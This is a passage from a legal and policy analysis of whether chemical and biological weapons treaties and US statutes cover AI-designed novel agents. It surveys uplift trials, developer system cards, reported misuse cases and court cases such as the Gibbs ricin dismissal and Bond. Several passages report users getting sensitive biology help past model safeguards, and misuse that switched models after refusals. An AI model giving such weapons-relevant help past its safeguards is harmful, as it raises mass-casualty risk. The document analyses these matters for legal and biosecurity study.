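# Whether existing chemical and biological weapons law can reach AI-enabled synthesis of novel agents

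## What do the chemical and biological weapons laws forbid, and where does AI enter?

Chemical and biological weapons law consists of the treaties and national statutes that forbid governments and private people to turn poisons and disease agents into weapons. The two main treaties are the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Treaties bind states rather than individuals, so each member state has to write the bans into its own criminal law. The United States did this with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 (BWATA) and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (CWCIA).

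All four texts were written with people handling dangerous material in mind. AI systems can now help design such material, plan how to make it and direct some of the laboratory work. They may propose a novel agent, meaning a toxic chemical, toxin or organism that is on no control list, whether designed from scratch or modified from a known one.

### The two conventions

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, but the BWC banned the weapons themselves and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents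 or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", in the wording UNODA reproduces, so it applies to a microbe built from a computer's design as well as one found in soil.

Article III forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to make or acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires them to take the national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent such work on their territory, and BWATA is one of those measures. Article X, however, commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful ends, so interpreting the treaty to treat every capable biology model as weapons assistance would conflict with that commitment.

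The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Unlike the BWC, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Article II defines "toxic chemical" broadly as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor to one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

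Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the BWC contains its own version. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the CWC's lists, and waterworks lawfully hold it by the tonne, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon once someone keeps it to gas people. The OPCW explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that any chemical intended for weapons purposes counts, listed or not. It also notes that toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both treaties.

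### The two American statutes

BWATA's main provisions are in section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), which sets out two offences. The more serious is knowingly developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring, acquiring, retaining or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It carries a maximum sentence of life and also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies. The lesser offence, which Congress added in 2001, is knowingly possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. It carries a maximum of ten years, and prosecutors need not show any plan to attack. When Congress passed the original Act, it recorded that it did not intend to restrain peaceful scientific research.

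The CWCIA's central ban, section 229 (*Prohibited activities* in the US Code), makes it unlawful to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, receive, stockpile, own, possess or use a chemical weapon, or threaten to use one. A court can imprison an offender for any number of years, or impose life imprisonment or death if the offender's action killed someone. The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, under the lower civil standard of proof.

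The statutes treat helpers differently, which matters when software provides some of the help. The CWCIA makes it a crime to "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to break the ban. The matching clause in BWATA covers only someone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization". That clause therefore doesn't cover someone who helps a lone individual pursue a biological weapon, and a prosecutor would need another legal basis, such as conspiracy or the general federal law on aiding a crime.

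Both statutes require the accused to have acted "knowingly". A courier who carries a vial of toxin in the honest belief that it holds vaccine has transferred a toxin, but not knowingly. American criminal law ranks the mental states that can make an act a crime, from most to least serious: purpose (wanting the result), knowledge, recklessness (seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway) and negligence (missing a risk that a careful person would have seen). Under the wording of either statute, proof that somebody was careless with a dangerous tool is not proof of an offence.

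Purpose is harder to establish because much weapons work looks like ordinary work. The materials, machines and skills are dual use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful ends, and software can be too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a drug discovery model that researchers repurposed, within hours, to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. The product's description would not have shown which of the two jobs the model was doing, so a court would have to infer the purpose from what the user typed, bought and kept.

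### Purposes, names and borders

Whether the bans described so far apply depends on purpose. Two other kinds of rules exist alongside them, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from expecting one kind of rule to do what another is meant to do.

List-based controls apply to agents by name. The best-known American example is the Federal Select Agent Program, under which the health and agriculture departments regulate who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins. Congress created its present legal basis in 2002, after anthrax letters had killed five people and made seventeen others ill. The CWC also has lists, called schedules, which identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. The schedules do not set the limits of the treaty's ban, and its Annex on Chemicals states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019). A new molecule may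 also already be listed, since some schedule entries describe whole chemical families by a general formula.

Export licensing applies to transfers abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items that may need a licence, depending on the destination, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Under catch-all controls, even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that it will go into a chemical or biological weapon. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) traces the international basis for these controls to Article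 III of the BWC, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, and the common lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting states.

Each kind of rule has a weakness where novel agents are concerned. An official can check a name against a list before anything ships, without having to judge intent, but the list doesn't cover an agent that nobody has thought to include. A purpose ban does cover unlisted agents, yet it gives an official little to check beforehand, and in practice it comes into play once someone has evidence of what a person intended. Export licensing can depend on either a name or a known purpose, but it doesn't apply when the user, model and laboratory are all American and all in the United States.

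### Which AI systems, and which steps

Several kinds of AI system matter here. General chatbots, built on large language models, find and explain scientific information, help plan experiments and suggest why one has failed. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Similar tools for chemistry propose molecules and plan how to make them. A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some vendors offer such tools with little or no check on who the user is, and that anyone can install the open-source ones on their own machine.

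AI agents are systems that break a goal into steps, call on other software and act on the results, sometimes over long periods and with little human guidance. (Because "agent" also means a germ or a poison in this field, the software is always called an "AI agent" here.) The last kind, the automated laboratory, comes in two forms. A cloud laboratory takes instructions over the internet and carries them out with robots at its own site, so the customer can be on another continent. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. The OPCW group cites a count, from a 2025 paper by the research institute RAND, of 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, and says most automated laboratories are in advanced research settings for now.

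Producing an agent involves digital and physical steps. The digital steps are gathering information, designing the agent, planning its production and placing the orders. The physical steps are making the DNA or the chemical, growing or purifying the product, testing it, producing more of it and releasing it. In biological work, DNA synthesis connects the two by turning a digital sequence into a physical molecule. How much AI helps at each step is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the help varies by stage, and Chan and colleagues find it concentrated in the digital steps.

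That division fits the statutes poorly. They ban physical things: agents, toxins, delivery systems and chemical weapons. On an ordinary reading, a sequence file or a synthesis plan is none of these. AI therefore contributes most at the stage where the statutes name the fewest banned items, and any case about the digital steps has to rest instead on the verbs "develop", "assist", "attempt" and "conspire".

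The OPCW group observes that when design software feeds a remote automated laboratory, a person can in principle obtain a complex molecule without handling the ingredients or operating any equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and glassware would then see only part of the activity.

### One chain, five links

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models biological misuse as a short path in which a developer builds and deploys a design tool, and a single malicious actor then uses it to design, produce and release an agent. Suppose instead that several people carry out the steps after deployment in turn.

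A user with some university science but no laboratory wants a toxic product and turns to a model that a company has trained and released. An AI agent running on that model chooses a design, splits the work into orders and sends them out. A supplier ships the materials, and a contract laboratory follows the instructions it receives and posts the user the finished product, which is not on any control list.

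| Link | Part in the chain | Contact with the material | Likely knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the goal, receives the product | Only at the end | The whole purpose |
| Developer | Trains the model and releases it | None | That some users may misuse it, but nothing about this one |
| AI agent | Turns the goal into designs and orders | None | Not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it |
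| Supplier | Sells DNA or chemicals | Handles the ingredients | A customer's name, an address and an order |
| Contract laboratory | Makes the product and ships it | Handles all of it | The instructions and whatever purpose the customer stated |

The case remains hypothetical. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory validation. But it shows how the elements of an offence can be split between different people. A weapons conviction requires a forbidden act and a guilty mind in the same defendant, or in people who have agreed to act together. Here the user has the guilty mind but handles no material until the parcel arrives. The supplier and the laboratory do all the handling before then, and may honestly believe that they are serving a drug company. The developer has neither handled the material nor had a guilty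 mind, though without the model there might have been no design.

The answer can depend on whether the product is a chemical or an organism, because that determines which statute applies and therefore which clause covers people who help. It can also depend on whether the user is malicious or merely curious and reckless, and on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close an account, but it can do neither after publishing the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

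Even a successful prosecution would usually come after the model was in circulation, so some lawyers and policy analysts have looked for ways to act earlier. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to regulate advanced AI models and autonomous laboratories above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. This was still a recommendation in August 2026. LawAI's memorandum on what the government could do without new legislation lists BWATA and the CWCIA among many options, because both let the government ask a court to stop forbidden conduct before it happens, though LawAI considers that use unlikely.

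The first question is therefore whether existing law reaches each link of the chain when the product is not on any list. The second is whether the same law could be used to license the training or release of the model itself before anyone has misused it.

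## How much have AI systems helped anyone make a new agent?

No public record shows anyone using AI to make a novel agent that can harm people. The existing evidence is scattered. Researchers have used AI to list thousands of toxic molecules and to design working viruses that infect bacteria. In other studies, chatbots helped beginners a great deal with tasks on a computer but little with laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025.

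### A file of molecules and sixteen viruses

The repurposed drug discovery model mentioned earlier belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. It normally proposed drug candidates and penalised predicted toxicity, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues explained in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the company's researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules.

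The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so the 40,000 are only predictions. Some may be impossible to make, or harmless once made, and nobody knows how many. The exercise does show that unlisted candidates are very easy to generate. In legal terms, though, the company held only a computer file and never a toxic chemical.

Biologists have gone further and built viruses designed by AI, using kinds that cannot infect people. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues had AI models write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, based on a small, well-studied natural virus. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses, with genomes substantially different from known natural ones. The developers of the underlying models had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants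 from the training data.

Those sixteen are the nearest thing on record to a novel agent that AI designed and a laboratory confirmed. Roughly nineteen designs in twenty failed, and the team, all specialists, could find out which ones only by making them. (Researchers have also had AI rewrite known toxins on a computer, which matters mostly to the companies that screen DNA orders.)

### What happened when beginners used chatbots

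Much of the public worry has been about people without training, and early trials found that AI had little effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) found no significant difference in how workable teams' plans for a biological attack were with or without a chatbot. The same year, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Both trials used models from 2023 and asked only for written answers.

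The largest public laboratory test ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless laboratory virus as the product. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so those filters do not explain the result.

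Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The group with AI did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI hindered people) to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

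The usual explanation for the null result, that novices lack tacit knowledge (the feel for laboratory work that people acquire by doing it), is incomplete. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Their summary chart shows the accuracy of such advice rising from mid-2025 to 2026. A beginner who failed because the model recommended the wrong materials might succeed with a better model, even without better laboratory skills. The null result therefore cannot safely be applied to the models of late 2026. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls for a trial of this kind every six months and adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world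 effect.

By contrast, AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Answers from novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as answers from novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though this comparison may favor the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the tools. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

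The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, from November 2026, in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. They used either Beam, made by the developer Reflection, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives a novice material help, but the trial is weak evidence for this. The sample was small, with one extreme outlier, and the trial compared the models only with each other, so it cannot show how either compares with no AI.

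### Specialists and the novel-weapon threshold

None of these trials required participants to make anything new. They tested general laboratory skills, answers to biology questions, or plans involving attacks or known viruses. Making a novel agent is specialist work, and GovAI notes that researchers still have to pilot ways of measuring how much AI helps specialists. For now, much of the public evidence comes from developers assessing their own products.

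Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, applies two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-class experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as above the lower threshold but judges it to be below the higher one.

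Outside experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Members of Anthropic's scientific staff then tried to design a novel or enhanced agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated the resulting plans as only marginally feasible. Testers complained that the model's original ideas were weak and that it made errors only an expert would catch.

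A less reassuring exercise in the same document had five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, spend 16 hours devising defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. The task was defensive and produced only written plans, but it is some evidence that AI can narrow the gap between specialists and other trained scientists.

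These panels were small, and the company that sells the model made the final decision. In June 2026, Anthropic had already called its verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, so the September verdict now applies to an older system.

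### Five cases from Anthropic's own records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers people's actual requests to AI models, rather than what a model could do in tests. It presents five cases of biological research that the company thought could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | Claude's part | What made it hard to read |
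|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya virus affecting spread and immune evasion | None on the grant application, which a filter blocked; later, editing of research outputs | Apparently civilian scientists, with work planned at a military institute |
| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | Planning and data analysis over several weeks, on weaker models | A credible institution and a plan at an early stage |
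| Immune-evasion genes in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafting a complete grant application in about an hour | A stated aim of weakening the virus |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for generating new ones | Help in developing both | A search for painkillers and other medicines that could also yield paralysing molecules |
| Redesign of several toxins by computer | Help with the research and with progress reports | A mostly medical framing, but a request to keep the toxins' identities vague |

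The venom and toxin cases come closest to a novel agent, but in both Anthropic describes only work on a computer and no finished product. Its safety filter mostly let these cases through. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained researchers working on new molecules. Control lists have much the same gap, since they are also designed around known dangers.

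Anthropic banned the users' accounts and adjusted its safeguards. In the chikungunya case it also shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator of the reselling platform behind that case returned within days, and the platform's customers could still get answers from a competitor's model when Claude refused. In the venom and toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was that the users were in places Anthropic does not serve. A company can close an account for breach of its terms without proving what the customer meant to do with a toxin, which a prosecutor under BWATA would have to prove.

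Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and says it does not assert that they meant harm. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, went further. The article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody. In August, Anthropic had given the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

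Even a scientist's honest account of the work might not establish its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation of its own cases because it withheld the names, countries and exact agents. The company also has a commercial interest in its proposed remedy, which is to reserve advanced biology features for customers it has vetted. Its wider search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

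### Is the laboratory still the obstacle?

People who look at this record disagree about how much protection the physical work provides. The US National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) took the more reassuring view. It found that AI tools could design toxins and other fairly simple structures but not a new virus from scratch, and that somebody still has to turn a design into a physical product. The sixteen bacterial viruses, which appeared six months later, weaken the claim about viruses, although King's team had a natural virus to copy from. They do not weaken the point about physical production.

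The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, treats AI agents and automated laboratories as eroding the tacit knowledge barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the barrier was never as high as people assumed, because the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. However, their argument is about the simplest path, and making a novel agent is unlikely to be that path.

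Automated laboratories are better evidence that AI is eroding the need for laboratory skill. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to Ginkgo Bioworks's cloud laboratory and gave it the harmless task of lowering the cost of making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system proposed experiments, had robots run them and learned from the results, testing more than 36,000 combinations. In *Nature* in 2026, scientists in Shanghai reported AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into experiments on DNA. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved no living cells, and nobody tested whether a novice could use it to do anything dangerous.

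On this evidence, skill is still the bottleneck in making novel agents, but who needs that skill is changing. In an automated laboratory, it shifts from the person who wants the product to the people who build and run the equipment.

The wording of the treaties and statutes determines whether the weapons bans cover an unlisted poison, regardless of how much AI helps people make one. The dispute over how much AI helps matters more for when a user's conduct becomes criminal. If making the product remains hard, a person with an AI-written plan and no laboratory is far from having a weapon, and a court may see only preparation. If an AI agent can place the orders and a remote laboratory can fill them, one instruction may start the whole process. The dispute also matters for developers, since it is difficult to say that a company assisted a crime if its model added little to what a search engine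 offers. It also affects where licensing would be useful. While laboratory work remains the obstacle, the case for controls on laboratories and suppliers is stronger, but the case for licensing models grows as software provides more of the necessary skill.

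## Does the law cover an agent that is on no list?

The law covers an unlisted agent in nearly every case. The main bans in both conventions and both American statutes depend on what a substance can do and what its holder wants it for, so they apply whether or not anyone has named it before. Novel agents do fall outside a separate group of offences that Congress tied to particular agents. Prosecutors can prove those offences without showing what the accused meant to do, so this gap helps a defendant somewhat.

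### Definitions that name no agent

Article I of the BWC covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" without defining either term or naming any specific agent. It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. At review conferences, the treaty's members have agreed that the article extends to artificially created or altered agents and their components. That includes an organism that a laboratory builds from an AI model's design.

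Article II of the CWC covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices specifically designed to release those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. The OPCW explains that each component counts separately, so a toxic chemical and the empty shell for it are both chemical weapons even when stored in separate buildings. The negotiators wanted the ban to keep up with science. *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge* (Crowley, Shang and Dando, 2018) quotes Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, who wrote in a 1994 commentary that "even toxic chemicals whose existence is not yet known are covered".

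The general purpose criterion is weaker where a permitted purpose is vague. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and Crowley and colleagues describe a dispute over which ones. In October 2002, Russian security forces released an aerosol of two anaesthetics to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and 125 of the 900 hostages died. A government that used AI to design a new incapacitating chemical could claim it was for law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members voted that law enforcement does not justify using such chemicals as aerosols, which limits that claim, but a government could still argue that other forms of delivery are allowed.

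U.S. law defines biological agents and toxins in more detail than the treaty does. Under section 178 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a biological agent is any microorganism or infectious substance, or any "naturally occurring, bioengineered or synthesized component" of one, that can cause death, disease or other malfunction in a living organism; deterioration of food, water, equipment, supplies or materials; or harmful changes to the environment. A toxin is the toxic material or product of an organism, or "a recombinant or synthesized molecule", whatever its origin and method of production. Poisonous derivatives and close chemical relatives also count. The 1989 Act did not mention engineered components, but Congress added bioengineered ones in 1996 and synthesised ones in 2002.

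Read literally, section 178's broad definition of a biological agent covers each of the sixteen AI-designed viruses that King's team built, because they kill bacteria, which are living organisms. This is so even though none of the viruses can infect a person. The work is lawful because its purpose is research.

Section 229F of the U.S. Code copies the CWC almost word for word, including its broad definition of a toxic chemical, which applies regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production. It defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. It refers to the CWC's schedules only as lists of chemicals that governments have picked out for verification. If somebody made one of the 40,000 molecules in the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals file and it proved poisonous, any amount of it would be a toxic chemical. It would also be a chemical weapon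 unless the maker had it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity consistent with that purpose.

If someone designs and synthesises a poison, US law may treat it as both a toxin under section 178 and a toxic chemical under section 229F. Prosecutors could then choose the chemical weapons statute, which covers more kinds of helper than the biological weapons statute. For a designed virus or bacterium, they would normally have only the biological weapons statute.

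Both definitions require that the substance be able to cause harm, which is harder to prove when the substance is new. A prosecutor can rely on decades of toxicology for a well-known poison, but the only evidence about a molecule that nobody has made before may be a model's prediction until a government laboratory has tested the sample. If the molecule turns out to be harmless, it is not a toxic chemical, and the prosecutor has to charge attempt instead.

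BWATA's purpose test is the phrase "for use as a weapon". Until 2001, the Act excluded peaceful purposes from this phrase. Congress then changed the definition, according to the amendment notes in the US Code, so that the phrase now includes developing or possessing an agent for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes. The test could therefore cover a person with no target in mind.

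### How ricin fell off a list

Section 175b of the U.S. Code applies only to agents on the federal list of select agents. It bars certain people, such as fugitives and those with a serious criminal conviction, from possessing a listed agent, and it makes it a crime for anyone else to possess one without registering. The maximum sentence is ten years for a barred person and five for an unregistered one. Prosecutors do not have to prove a hostile purpose. The health department's rules extend the list to genetically modified forms of the agents on it, so someone who makes a small change to a listed virus must still register it. But if the virus is changed so much that it becomes a different organism, its original listing no longer covers it.

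A Georgia prosecution showed that a law based on a list can fail to cover even a well-known poison. In February 2017 William Christopher Gibbs drove to a hospital in Fannin County, fearing that he had exposed himself to ricin, a poison found in castor beans. A bottle in his car tested positive for it. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing a select agent without registration, but Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge in September 2018 because section 175b as it then stood did not cover ricin.

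The cause was an outdated cross-reference, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019). In December 2004 Congress amended the offence to refer to sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the health department's regulations. Three months later the department reorganised those regulations and put the list containing ricin in section 73.3, but Congress did not correct the statute. Prosecutors told Story that this was a clerical error and that Congress had always meant to ban ricin. According to WSOC-TV's *Ricin charges dropped against Georgia white supremacist* (2018), Story answered that Congress "had ample opportunity to amend the statute" over 14 years and that judges could not amend it themselves.

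The U.S. Congress passed a fix in July 2019. Section 175b now refers to part 73 of the regulations as a whole, so the department can move its lists within that part without removing anything from the offence.

The Committee overstated the gap when it wrote that the government could not bring cases over toxins missing from the list. The government could not bring them under section 175b, but section 175 still applied to ricin, and Story left open the possibility of a charge under another federal law. In 2014 a jury convicted two other Georgia men of plotting to kill federal agents and judges with ricin, and each received ten years. The government had a weaker case against Gibbs. Any charge under section 175 would have made his purpose an issue, and WSOC-TV reported that he allegedly worked alone and that prosecutors never said what they thought he planned to do with the poison.

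Correcting the cross-reference brought ricin back into the offence after it had dropped out by accident. The repair does not help with novel agents, because the officials who write the list cannot include a toxin they have never heard of.

### Smallpox as a percentage

Section 175c, which Congress passed in 2004, defines a forbidden virus partly by its genome. The section makes it a crime to knowingly produce, engineer, synthesise, acquire or possess variola, the virus that causes smallpox, without authority from the health secretary. It has no exception for private research, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. It defines variola virus as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that "contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of variola major or of the milder variola minor.

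If the variola genome were 1,000 letters long (the real one is nearly 200 times longer), a derivative would have to keep at least 851 of the original letters to meet the section's requirement of more than 85 percent. A redesign that replaced 200 letters would fall well short. Natural variation is far smaller than the section allows. Strains collected in Bangladesh in 1975 and India in 1967 are 99.2 percent identical, according to a volume from the National Academies Press, so they would differ by 8 letters.

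Even how to calculate the percentage is open to dispute. Suppose the original sequence has 1,000 letters, and a derivative keeps 900 of them and gains 300 from elsewhere. The derivative contains 90 percent of the variola sequence, but variola makes up only 75 percent of the new genome. The word "contains" supports the 90 percent figure, though a defence lawyer would surely argue for 75 percent.

Section 175c still covers a virus below the limit if it can cause human smallpox, though this would be difficult to prove when nobody can test the virus on people. If the virus causes some other disease, section 175 still applies, but the 25-year minimum sentence would not, and the government would have to address the defendant's purpose, which section 175c does not require.

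A genome written by an AI model might fall outside the section even if it shared more than 85 percent of the sequence, because the section also requires it to be a "derivative". In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008), government lawyers concluded that this means a virus that people have produced, synthesised or engineered from variola major or its components, and they did not think a close genetic relationship was enough by itself. Someone who edits variola DNA clearly makes a derivative, but a model trained on many related viruses might write a similar genome without anyone starting from variola. The lawyers had no reason to consider that case in 2008. Where doubt remained, they applied the rule of lenity, under which an ambiguous criminal statute is read in favour of the accused. Their opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind courts,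 but a defendant could make the same argument.

The percentage threshold can also be too broad. The health department had asked for the opinion because, by at least one method of comparison, harmless relatives of variola might share more than 85 percent of its sequence, and researchers use some of those relatives to make smallpox vaccine. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity had recommended repealing the section, arguing that science did not allow a meaningful definition based on sequence similarity alone. Congress has kept the section. The board's objection is stronger now that software can propose genomes, because sequence similarity is a poor guide to what a virus does.

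### What listing the Novichok agents changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention covered the Novichok nerve agents before they were added to its schedules. Soviet chemists developed them late in the Cold War, and they were still unlisted in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same kind of poison. Governments could call the attack a use of chemical weapons without amending the treaty, because the agent was a toxic chemical and assassination is not a permitted purpose.

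Later that year Crowley and colleagues recommended considering the Novichok agents for the schedules. In November 2019 the members agreed to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020. This was the first addition to the schedules since the treaty opened for signature.

The agents went into Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules. A member state may make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. It must declare the facilities that make them and admit inspectors. It may transfer them only to another member, with notice to the OPCW. Novichok weapons were already illegal at the time of the Salisbury attack, but the listing gave inspectors something to check before an attack, which the ban alone had not done. Crowley and colleagues also wanted the OPCW to adapt its analytical methods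 and databases to toxic chemicals outside the schedules, because inspectors may otherwise be poorly equipped to recognise them.

Adding the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took 20 months from the Salisbury attack to the vote, although specialists had known about them for decades. Under the guidelines that the OPCW reprints, members deciding what belongs in Schedule 1 consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk because of its "high potential for use". The Novichok agents had that history. A molecule newly designed by an AI model would not, so members proposing to list it would have to argue from its potential. Some of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals, including relatives that no one has made, but they would not cover a poison with an unfamiliar structure.

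### Bond, Perez and the reach of federal law

American courts do not always apply these definitions literally. The Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist whose husband had fathered a child with her close friend. Over several months, Bond spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 of the U.S. criminal code, which makes it a crime to knowingly use a chemical weapon. Read literally, the section covered her conduct because the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose.

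All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that states normally punish local assaults and that Congress would have had to say clearly that it meant to take over that job. He wrote that the government's reading would have turned a law about war, assassination and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". The other three justices thought the text plainly covered Bond and would have ruled for her on constitutional grounds.

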